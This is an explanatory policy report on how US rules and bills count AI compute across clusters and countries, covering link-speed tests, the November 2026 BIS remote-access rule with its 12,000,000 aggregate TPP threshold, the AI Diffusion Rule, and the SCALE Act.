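Ownership is recorded, and the owner is an obvious party to hold responsible. But in this case the developer controls 105,000 chips and owns only 60,000. Neither the developer nor the cloud company owns enough chips to exceed the threshold at 16 bits, although the training run uses more than enough. Companies could also divide a cluster among subsidiaries. A rule could close these gaps by counting rented chips and those owned by related companies, but if it included unconnected machines, it would limit a buyer's total compute rather than the size of a cluster.

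Link speed is a closer measure of whether machines can work together. Every server on each campus connects to a local network at 400 gigabits per second or more, and the fiber lines between the campuses carry 800. With a threshold of 300 gigabits per second, all 120,000 chips belong to one cluster because an unbroken chain of links above that speed connects them. They would also have counted as one cluster under BIS's proposal if long-distance fiber qualified as "data center networking", a term the proposal did not define.

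The result depends on details that have little effect on training. The company could replace the ten 800-gigabit lines with forty 200-gigabit lines. The total bandwidth would still be 8,000 gigabits per second, but no single line would exceed 300, so a test of individual links would treat the campuses as separate clusters. Adding up the lines, as MIRI's draft does, avoids this problem but ignores how many servers share them. Each campus has 7,500 servers, so the fiber gives each server only about 1 gigabit per second if they all use it at once. Inside the campus, a server with eight 400-gigabit ports has 3,200. The total is far above both limits, but each server's share is below even the draft's limit of 25.

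A regulator could instead base the test on bandwidth per server or per chip. That would treat the two campuses as separate clusters, which would be correct if the training run needed constant heavy traffic between all the machines. But developers can now train a model across distant sites that exchange data less often, so a regulator can no longer infer from slow links that two sites are working separately.

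A shared workload is the most direct evidence that machines form one cluster. Using it as the test would count the rented chips and exclude the 15,000 that the cloud company uses for other customers. But workloads can change from day to day. If the developer stopped renting, its largest cluster would immediately shrink to 60,000 chips, even though the hardware and its connections stayed the same. A regulator also could not see the boundary from outside the building, and would depend on the operator's records of which jobs ran where. A rule could instead count all machines that are able to share a workload, whether or not they are doing so. That boundary would be more stable, but regulators would again have to decide how good the links must be. The November 2026 US rule's definition of "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole, falls somewhere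 between these two tests.

Where a cluster ends determines whether this developer has to report anything under the 10^20 threshold, but it doesn't affect whether the developer exceeds MIRI's limit, because each building alone holds 1,250 times the permitted number of H100s. Under that lower limit, the hard cases are small groups of chips. Ten offices with eight H100s each and ordinary internet connections would share neither a building nor a fast link, so they would form a cluster only if someone networked them to work together. The draft forbids dispersing chips or rotating them among sites to avoid the definition, but enforcing those rules also depends on finding out what small groups of chips are doing.

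### When the links matter more than the chip

All of these tests use link speed to decide which machines to count, but not to calculate the total. They therefore leave out much of what makes a rack-scale system different. Such a system uses links nearly as fast as those inside a normal server to connect far more chips, so software can treat them almost as a single large processor.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, 18 times the speed of a 400-gigabit network port. Nine ordinary servers with eight of the same chips each would have the same aggregate TPP, but only chips in the same server would share fast links. Traffic between servers would have to use the network.

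A simplified example shows how much communication between chips can slow training. Suppose a chip takes 90 milliseconds to calculate each step of a training run and must then send 9 gigabytes of results to other chips.

| Chip and link | Calculation | Transfer | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast chip, 900 GB/s link | 90 ms | 10 ms | 100 ms |
| Fast chip, 50 GB/s link | 90 ms | 180 ms | 270 ms |
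| Chip with a third of the speed, 900 GB/s link | 270 ms | 10 ms | 280 ms |

The slower chip with good links finishes almost as soon as the chip that is three times as fast but has poor links. Engineers reduce the waiting by sending some results while the chips are still calculating. If sending and calculating could overlap completely, the last two rows would fall to 180 and 270 milliseconds. Even then, the fast chip would be only 1.5 times as fast in practice, despite having three times the TPP.

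Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 applies this logic on a larger scale, connecting 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks with links of nearly 400 gigabytes per second per chip. An Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, or 30 percent of a Blackwell chip's.

| System | Chips | TPP per chip | Aggregate TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 40,000 | 2.9 million | about 180 |
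| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | about 12,000 | about 4.6 million | about 290 |

Huawei is far behind Nvidia when individual chips are compared, but about 60 percent ahead when whole systems are compared. The system comparison favors Huawei because its system has more than five times as many chips and uses far more electricity, and Nvidia's customers can also connect several racks. But Huawei's chips would be much less useful without links that let all 384 work closely together, and a buyer who cannot get the best chips can partly make up for it with better networking.

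Scher and colleagues name both systems as examples of covered clusters, and both exceed the draft's limit by more than ten times. A test like BIS's would also treat each as a single cluster. But it would not distinguish the NVL72 from nine servers joined by 400-gigabit ports, because both arrangements exceed the 300-gigabit cutoff and have the same total. CTP similarly did not distinguish among links above its 20-megabyte cutoff. A regulator who cared about the difference would need to report bandwidth alongside capacity or discount chips with slower links, and the second option would bring back the complexity that led BIS to abandon CTP.

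### Clusters in the 2026 bills

Congress has so far shown more interest in developers and models than in clusters. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals to regulate the most advanced AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. It mentions no cluster threshold in any of the three.

According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It placed heavier duties on those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement released by Rep. Obernolte's office, defends the focus on research and development spending as a way to spare smaller companies. Such compute and financial tests would not cover a cloud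 company that owned an enormous cluster but trained no models of its own. They would also apply to a new developer later than a cluster threshold could, because the hardware has to be in place before training begins.

The SAFE AI Act might lead indirectly to a cluster limit. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing capacity is plausibly one of these inputs. To limit clusters, the center would have to decide for itself where a cluster ends. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

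Reps. Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer have proposed a power threshold for whole facilities. Their bill would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). If an H100 and its share of the servers, network and cooling draw about 1.4 kilowatts, 50 megawatts can power roughly 36,000 H100s. At 16-bit precision, those chips would have about a third of the computing capacity set in the 2023 order. As chips improve, more computing would fit under the 50-megawatt threshold, while fewer chips would fit under a threshold in operations per second.

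## How does the November 2026 US rule count compute across data centers?

While those bills were before Congress, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a threshold on aggregate compute by regulation. Since November 19, 2026, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) has required a license to supply listed AI chips to some data centers. The requirement applies if the supplier knows the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

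The rule targets remote access to advanced chips. A Chinese company needed a license to buy the most powerful US chips, but it could rent the same chips from a data center in a third country because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat computing over a network as an export. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this loophole and the suspicion that Megaspeed International, a data center company in Singapore, sold such access to Chinese customers. The rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls" and, following a presidential order, refers to AI as "super intelligence".

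### Which chips the rule covers

The rule covers chips in ECCN 3A090 and computers in 4A090, along with related software and technology. It also covers items that meet the same chip limits but that BIS classifies elsewhere, for example as encryption equipment. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips, which has its own paragraph in 3A090.

Foreign-made products usually fall outside the EAR if controlled US parts make up only a small share of their value. According to Morrison Foerster, that exception does not apply here. A listed US chip stays covered even after a foreign manufacturer builds it into its own server.

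Each chip is therefore classified before any TPP is added up. The 9,900 small chips in the earlier example, each with a TPP of 1,599, have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million. An operator could rent all of them to a Chinese company without needing a license under section 744.24, because none is a listed item.

Data centers that mix listed and unlisted chips are harder to assess. Suppose an operator rents 700 H100s (11.1 million aggregate TPP) and 2,000 of the small chips (3.2 million) to a Chinese company. The operator exceeds the threshold only if the small chips count. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as an amount of compute, not an amount of listed hardware, so they might count. Even if they do, the license requirement would apply only to the H100s.

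### What a supplier has to know

Anyone who exports the chips, reexports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if they have "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoided finding out. BIS also expects exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who directly or indirectly owns or controls them.

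A server maker cannot tell from an order alone whether the sale needs a license. One hundred servers with eight H100s each have 12.7 million aggregate TPP, but the sale may not need a license if the operator rents most of them to Japanese banks. A single server could need one if it is going to a data center that already provides Chinese companies with more compute than the threshold. Read literally, the rule would require a license even if the new server were for a Japanese bank, because the test is whether the chips will be used in such a data center. The seller therefore has to learn about the operator's other customers, and possibly about its other sites.

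### Whose use counts

A customer counts if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country (Country Group D:5 in the EAR). That group includes China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong. The location of the customer's staff does not matter, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts and the Shanghai office of an American company does not.

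The Bureau of Industry and Security already applied the same headquarters test to companies that receive chips. For example, a Chinese cloud company needed a license to obtain listed chips for its own data center in another country. The new rule also applies the test to companies that use the chips remotely.

Access can be direct or indirect. If an operator rents servers to a reseller in Dubai, and the reseller rents them to a developer in Shenzhen, the developer's use counts. An operator that sells through resellers therefore needs information about the resellers' customers as well as its own.

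### How large is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP?

Aggregate TPP is a plain sum. The August 2026 text of the EAR, reproduced by CustomsMobile, instructed license applicants to add up the TPP of each integrated circuit. Unlike CTP, aggregate TPP has no discount for slow links or large installations, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends only on their TPP ratings.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
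|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,824 | about 758 |
| Blackwell, as in the GB200 | 40,000 | 300, or a little over four 72-chip racks |
| Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 200, or a little under three 72-chip racks |

Blackwell Ultra's higher rating comes only from its 4-bit speed, so a customer that trains at 8 bits reaches the threshold with a third less usable performance.

At 16 bits, the threshold corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. This is about 1/133 of the 10^20 in the 2023 executive order and about 47 times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 758 H100s would draw about one megawatt.

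In the introduction to the rule, BIS explains that the control applies at "a computing power level that can be used for training or running" advanced models. BIS argues that such models could support military and intelligence work, including weapons development and cyber-espionage. This explains why BIS wanted a limit but doesn't determine a particular number, since far fewer than 758 H100s can run an advanced model.

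For training, 12,000,000 is a low limit. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilization, hardware at the threshold would need about 386 days to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years for 10^26. Training at 8 bits would roughly halve those times. A Chinese company that stayed under the threshold at one data center could still fine-tune models and train small ones there, but a model at the 10^26 level would be obsolete before it finished training.

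### Installed capacity or capacity supplied?

The most natural reading is that the threshold applies to the compute a data center provides to covered companies, not to all the compute it has installed. BIS refers to data centers that give these companies access to "a significant volume of computing power," and Morrison Foerster describes the control as applying when access exceeds the threshold. On this reading, an operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without a license under section 744.24.

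It is less clear whether an operator should total each customer's compute separately or add together the compute of all covered customers. The law firm Wiley describes the threshold as applying to computing power provided "to an entity" (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026), which suggests a separate total for each customer. Morrison Foerster refers to compute provided to or for "companies", which suggests a combined total. BIS's own introduction uses the singular for the license requirement on new shipments and the plural for later changes of use.

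Each reading has a drawback. If each customer has its own total, an operator could supply 20 Chinese companies with 700 H100s each, or 222 million aggregate TPP, and stay below the threshold for every one of them. If the totals are combined, a company that rents 50 chips could be using a data center that needs a license because of other tenants it doesn't know about. The combined reading fits BIS's aim of limiting what Chinese companies can do with rented chips, but separate totals are closer to what any one developer could use for training.

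Counting also gets harder when customers share chips. If a company rents whole servers by the month, the operator can multiply the number of chips by each chip's TPP. But suppose the company uses 1,500 H100s for 12 hours a day and other customers use them for the other 12. Its peak access is 23.7 million aggregate TPP, nearly twice the threshold, while its average over the day is 11.9 million, just below it. Since TPP is a rate, the peak seems the better measure, but an operator that used the average would reach the opposite conclusion about whether it needs a license.

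### Linked data centers

The threshold applies both to single data centers and to "linked data centers". Otherwise, an operator could stay under it by splitting a large customer's chips between two buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if a network lets them operate as one, pooling resources, spreading work across sites and keeping copies of the same data.

This definition is based on how the operator runs the sites, whereas the 2023 order's was based on whether they were connected at over 100 gigabits per second. An operator therefore cannot avoid it by replacing one fast cable with several slower ones. But it fits ordinary cloud services better than it fits training. Large cloud companies routinely copy data between distant regions and send requests to whichever site has room, so their sites could count as linked even if the connections were far too slow to train a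 model across them. Two sites used together for a single training run, but with otherwise separate customers and data, might fit the definition less well, although the run would clearly share resources.

Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS might add the sites' compute together, and whether to separate the compute that serves covered customers from the rest. It also lists the threshold and how BIS aggregates compute as key issues for comments to the agency. The regulation is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented on it. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

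### Changes of use and existing services

Under the EAR, a change in what an item is used for can count as a transfer even if the item stays where it is. If an overseas data center starts providing covered companies with more than the threshold, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must get a license, even if that party took no part in the original purchase. If the requirement applied only at the time of sale, an operator could easily avoid it by installing the chips first and signing up Chinese customers later.

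Data centers that provided this much compute to covered companies before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Under this wording, the operator must have the license by the deadline, not just have applied for it.

The rule's treatment of existing services is one of its more contentious parts. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes significant but "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* reports that BIS had previously said bona fide data center operators otherwise complying with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing their advanced chips. Operators could reasonably have taken that as permission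 to continue their existing services. BIS in effect responds that it already required licenses for chips destined for Chinese-headquartered companies, and that renting the chips to the same companies raises the same concern.

Chips used for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the posts in a social media feed, are exempt because BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exemption covers a large commercial use, but it means that hardware data alone is not enough to determine whether an operator needs a license. The same H100s can rank products and later train a language model, so the operator has to know what its customers are running.

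### An operator with two sites

Suppose a Japanese company runs data centers in Tokyo and Osaka with 2,000 H100s each. It balances workloads between them and copies customers' data to both, so the two data centers are linked. A developer headquartered in Shanghai rents 400 H100s in Tokyo and 200 in Osaka for training. A retailer in Singapore with an ultimate parent in Beijing rents another 250 in Osaka. Japanese and European companies use the other 3,150.

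| What the operator adds up | H100s | Aggregate TPP | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything installed at one site | 2,000 | 31.6 million | Yes |
| Covered customers at Osaka alone | 450 | 7.1 million | No |
| Shanghai developer, both sites | 600 | 9.5 million | No |
| All covered customers, both sites | 850 | 13.5 million | Yes |

The choice is between the last two rows, and here it decides whether the operator needs a license. Under the first row's count, almost any sizable data center would need a license as soon as it took on one small Chinese customer. That fits poorly with the phrase "significant volume", which describes the compute that covered companies receive. The second row's count leaves out the links between the sites.

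The combined total also depends on the retailer's workload. If the retailer uses its 250 H100s only to recommend products, they are presumably exempt, and the total falls to 9.5 million. If it then starts training a chatbot on the same chips, the total returns to 13.5 million. On the combined reading, the operator would need a license for this change of use, even though its chips and customers are the same as before.

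Suppose one of the European companies is a reseller that rents 200 of its H100s to the Shanghai developer. The developer's total rises to 800 H100s, or 12.7 million aggregate TPP, so the operator exceeds the threshold even if it counts each customer separately. The operator may have no record of the arrangement unless it requires resellers to name their customers.

The operator could respond by ending the links between its sites. Without the reseller's chips, each site would then provide less than 7.2 million aggregate TPP to covered companies, and neither would need a license. This would hamper the Shanghai developer if it was training one model across both sites, but not if it was answering users' requests, which independent sites can easily divide between them.

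The developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators. It would have access to 3,500 chips and 55.4 million aggregate TPP, but each operator would be below the threshold as long as nobody linked their data centers. The rule limits how much compute covered companies get from one data center or linked group, not how much a company gets in total.

### Where chip-level rules still decide

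The same regulation added a license requirement for listed chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an elevated risk of diversion. This requirement has no aggregate threshold. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, but they must file monthly reports to qualify, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties such as import restrictions.

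Most transactions therefore depend on the type of chip, its destination and the company receiving it, before anyone needs to calculate a total.

| Transaction | Does the amount of compute matter? |
|---|---|
| H100s for a Chinese company's own data center abroad | No, one chip can need a license |
| H100s for a Malaysian operator with no US parent | No, one chip can need a license |
| H100s for a Japanese operator that serves Chinese companies | Yes, above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |
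| Chips outside 3A090 for the same Japanese operator | No, section 744.24 does not apply |

The aggregate threshold has an independent effect mainly in the third case and when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced and formally rescinded in the same document, also used aggregate TPP for listed chips, but it would have counted purchases. One of its exceptions allowed up to 26,900,000 TPP a year for a single recipient, according to BIS.

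BIS also reviews applications under section 744.24 differently from applications to ship chips to China. For shipments to China, the more lenient policy of January 2026 covers the H200 but not Blackwell chips, whose TPP is too high. That policy also covers only chips that were on sale in the United States by January 13, 2026, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). Under section 744.24, BIS reviews all applications case by case. On paper, BIS is therefore more open to a Chinese company renting hundreds of Blackwells abroad than to a shipment of one Blackwell to China, though it could still refuse most applications in practice.

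### Responses from industry and analysts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS's technical staff would normally work out how to measure a threshold like this one, so the comment period may matter more than usual.

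According to Wiley, BIS has considerably narrowed its old position on cloud computing but has not entirely overturned it. Below the threshold, renting chips to a Chinese company can still be legal without a license.

Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients under the rule could expose them to lawsuits, Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. Before the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told data center operators to keep Chinese customers to 49 percent of their business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. Because that limit was a share of business rather than an amount of compute, it would have let larger operators rent more compute to Chinese customers. If the share refers to chips, an operator with 1,000 H100s could rent out 490 of them under Nvidia's limit and stay well below BIS's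 threshold. An operator with 2,000 could rent out 980, which have 15.5 million aggregate TPP, and would need a license if one Chinese company rented them all.

The rule affected the market within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's work, puts the cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule at $12.58 billion. The aggregate threshold probably accounts for only part of these effects, because shipments to those four countries now need licenses regardless of quantity, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent.

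Nanos and colleagues also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is more than a thousand times the power of an installation at BIS's threshold. A limit on what data centers rent to Chinese companies does not affect chips already smuggled into China, although the new licenses for countries with a high risk of diversion may reduce further smuggling.

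Another gap is that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. Section 744.24 applies only if there is an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, and buying and installing chips in the United States involves none of these.

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese AI developers may do more of their training in China and run their finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The threshold gives them some reason to, because training a large model requires many chips working closely together, and the rule adds up compute most reliably when chips are arranged that way. Answering users' requests needs much less coordination, so a developer could spread that work over many small, unlinked data centers, each providing less than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

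## Can a limit be set on the total compute of a buyer or a country?

A Chinese developer that rents chips from five unrelated operators can stay below the November 2026 threshold at each one. To prevent this, a regulator would have to add up all the compute the developer uses, wherever the chips are. Since January 2025, US officials and lawmakers have designed several limits that come closer to this, some for companies and others for whole countries, but all of them leave out some chips.

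### The AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2025, US controls aimed to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added limits on large quantities going to most other countries. BIS reasoned that it could influence where developers trained the most advanced models by controlling where large numbers of chips went. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the goal as keeping the world's AI on "American rails".

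The rule required a license to export the most powerful chips, those in paragraph 3A090.a, to any country. It largely exempted 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and kept the existing restrictions on arms-embargoed countries. Every other country, including India, Switzerland and Yemen, received an allocation for 2025 through 2027.

The standard allocation was 790,000,000 TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Harithas (2025) estimates in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion. A country could double its allocation by giving the US government certain assurances, but as of July 2025 no country was listed as having done so (CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025)). The allocation covered 2025 through 2027, so a country that used it up in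 the first year could not import more before 2028.

Small orders and approved data center operators had separate limits.

| Who the limit applied to | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A country outside the exempt and embargoed groups | 790,000,000 TPP for 2025–2027 | about 50,000 |
| A company making small purchases | 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year | about 1,700 |
| An approved operator from one of the capped countries | A ceiling that rose each year | about 100,000 by the end of 2025, 270,000 by 2026 and 320,000 by 2027 |
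| An approved US operator | At least 50 percent of its AI compute in the United States, at least 75 percent there and in exempt countries combined, and at most 7 percent in any one other country | no fixed number |

The small-purchase limit covered a company's total purchases from all suppliers in a year. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a company could not multiply its limit by ordering through subsidiaries.

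The limits on US operators would have grown with each company's total compute. For example, a company with a million H100-equivalents worldwide could have put up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia, and a company with two million could have put up to 140,000 there. Operators had to meet strict security requirements to gain approval.

Small purchases and approved operators' chips did not count toward a country's allocation, so a single approved company could have held more than six times its country's standard allocation of compute.

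### One country's account

For a hypothetical country with the standard allocation, the table compares, through 2027, BIS's count with the chip capacity actually in the country, in millions of TPP.

| Event | BIS's count | Actual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 H100s are already installed before 2025 | 0 | +190 |
| BIS licenses 20,000 H100s, which arrive in 2025 | +316 | +316 |
| Ten companies buy the maximum under the small-order exception in 2026 | 0 | +269 |
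| BIS licenses 10,000 Blackwell chips, which arrive in 2026 | +400 | +400 |
| An approved operator installs 50,000 H100s | 0 | +791 |
| A local company buys 8,000 Ascend 910C chips from Huawei | 0 | +96 |
| A data center scraps 4,000 of the licensed H100s | 0 | −63 |
| Smugglers take another 5,000 of them to China | 0 | −79 |
| **Total** | **716** | **1,920** |

By BIS's count, the country has room for another 74 million TPP, or about 1,800 Blackwell chips, but it already has well over twice the compute it was allocated.

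According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the agency would start counting TPP against the allocation on January 1, 2025 (the rule itself set the start at its effective date, January 13). BIS would add the TPP of each license it approved, so a license would use up part of the allocation before the chips arrived.

It was less clear whether a country could scrap old chips to make room for new ones. BIS called the allocations limits on the "installed base", which might suggest that it could. But the agency's public dashboard tracked TPP "licensed to date", a total that would not fall when an owner retired a chip. Harithas also describes an allocation that countries could use up but not replenish.

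Smuggled chips would have distorted the count in both directions. The 5,000 H100s that went to China would still have counted toward the total of the country they left, which would have given its government some reason to prevent smuggling. Chips smuggled into that country would not have been counted.

The allocation therefore limited license approvals rather than national compute. This was partly deliberate, because BIS wanted the low default limit to encourage companies to seek approved status and accept its security conditions.

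### How the rule ended

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It also told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

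The allocations nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury reports that GAO considered the order not to enforce the rule to be itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. The planned rescission was not yet open to the same review because BIS had not taken the formal steps to carry it out.

BIS sent a replacement titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The November 2026 rule removed the allocations. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule kept a few parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, including a license exception for chip manufacturing, but BIS did not set new national totals.

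### Ten percent of the US total

In an August 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, suggested limiting China's aggregate compute to 10 percent of the US total (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Before approving a license, BIS would consider how much the proposed sale would add to China's aggregate.

The letter defines China's aggregate as the sum of its own chip production and the chips sold into China. It cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make up to 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while US companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips. Ignoring differences in performance, a limit of 10 percent of the US figure would be 1.4 million chips. If Huawei made 200,000, China could import 1.2 million.

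These figures cover one year, but the letter also refers to the total compute "that a nation possesses", which would include chips from earlier years. A regulator would have to choose whether to limit annual additions or the installed total. Limiting additions would not require an estimate of existing chips, but China could start far above 10 percent and stay there for years. Limiting the total would account for that starting point, but regulators would have to estimate how many older chips still work.

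Under either version, the United States could export only what is left of the limit after China's own production is subtracted. If Huawei doubled its output to 400,000 chips, the room for imports would fall to 1 million. If China's own production passed 10 percent of the US total, even refusing all further exports would not bring China back under the limit. Production problems in China would leave more room for American sales.

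The letter paired this cap with a limit on individual chips, which could be only slightly better than the best chips China could make in commercial quantities. It proposed applying the same chip limit to cloud services, but its formula for the total left out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

### Half of American sales

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security made chips such as the H200 eligible for case-by-case review and adopted a narrower quantity limit for them. An applicant must show that the quantity exported to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of the quantity of the same product shipped to US customers for use in the United States.

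The introduction to the rule refers to shipments, but the binding text counts aggregate TPP. Both measures give the same result because the chips on both sides of the comparison are identical. A version of a chip with a different TPP, memory bandwidth or other listed specification counts as a separate product.

The US total runs from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. If American customers had bought a million H200s by then, the limit for China and Macau would be 500,000. That is 7.9 billion TPP, ten times the standard country allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule. The limit would stop rising, but not fall, once American buyers moved on to newer chips.

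The ratio discourages manufacturers from designing chips mainly for China, because a product with no US sales has a limit of zero. It also caps total licensed sales of eligible chips at half of what US customers bought of those models. But it does not limit China's total compute, since it leaves out domestic production and smuggled chips.

The manufacturer can calculate this ratio from its own sales records. A server maker that buys H200s and applies to export finished machines would find it harder, because it would need Nvidia's figures to know how many H200s had gone to US customers in total.

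### The SCALE Act

Moolenaar turned the 2025 proposal into a bill in April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, contains a limit on individual chips and another on the national total.

An exported chip could have at most 110 percent of the performance of the best chip that China mass-produces. A Chinese chip would count as mass-produced only if it were in sustained production at a volume that could meet at least 25 percent of annual demand from "entities of concern", broadly companies and other organizations tied to China and other listed countries. If no Chinese chip met that test, the Commerce Department would have to deny all exports to these entities.

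If Huawei's Ascend 910C, with a TPP of about 12,000, qualified, the limit would be about 13,200. The H200, at 15,824, would exceed it. The department would set similar limits for interconnect bandwidth and memory, so a chip could meet the TPP limit and still fail one of the others.

The bill keeps the national limit but halves it. The department would presume denial if a license would push "adversary AI hardware" above 5 percent of the hardware present in the United States and intended for use there. It could still approve some licenses under that presumption, whereas the 110 percent limit calls for outright denial.

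Moolenaar argues in the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), that objective metrics would protect national security while giving American businesses a level playing field. The announcement gives no reason for cutting the national limit from 10 to 5 percent. The bill had no cosponsors by June 2026 and had not advanced since its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026).

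The bill counts much more than the 2025 letter did. Adversary hardware includes everything installed in China, Russia, Iran and the other listed countries, as well as chips elsewhere that entities of concern can use remotely. Chinese-made and smuggled chips count if officials can estimate how many there are. Because the bill refers to installed hardware, scrapped chips should drop out of the total.

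Some definitions could greatly change the result. The bill counts hardware "accessible" to an entity of concern, and its annual assessment would cover hardware "legally available" to one through remote access. Officials could count only the chips that Chinese companies actually rent, or every chip that a foreign cloud company may legally rent to them. The second count might exceed 5 percent of the US total without any new exports.

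Entities of concern also include any company in which nationals of the listed countries ultimately own more than 10 percent. Read literally, this definition covers a California startup whose Chinese founder owns 15 percent. The startup's chips could then count as both US and adversary hardware.

The 5 percent test appears to apply separately to each metric, which could matter for China because its systems rely heavily on fast links. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has about 1.6 times the aggregate TPP of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 but about 2.4 times the combined interconnect bandwidth. If China built many such systems, it could reach 5 percent of the US total for bandwidth well before it reached 5 percent for TPP.

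Like the November 2026 rule, the bill leaves out chips just below the existing chip limits, so they don't count toward the total unless the Commerce Secretary designates them as AI hardware.

### What does a cap on quantity achieve?

Moolenaar warns in his letter of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", where a buyer makes up for weaker chips by buying more of them. A limit on a buyer's total compute addresses this directly if it counts the weaker chips.

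Quantity also matters for smuggling. Harithas describes the AI Diffusion Rule as an attempt to reduce the global surplus of chips that could reach China, rather than police every possible route. Fewer chips in countries with weak enforcement would plausibly reduce opportunities for diversion, although the effect depends on who holds them. Fifty thousand chips in one closely inspected data center may pose less risk of diversion than 5,000 spread among resellers.

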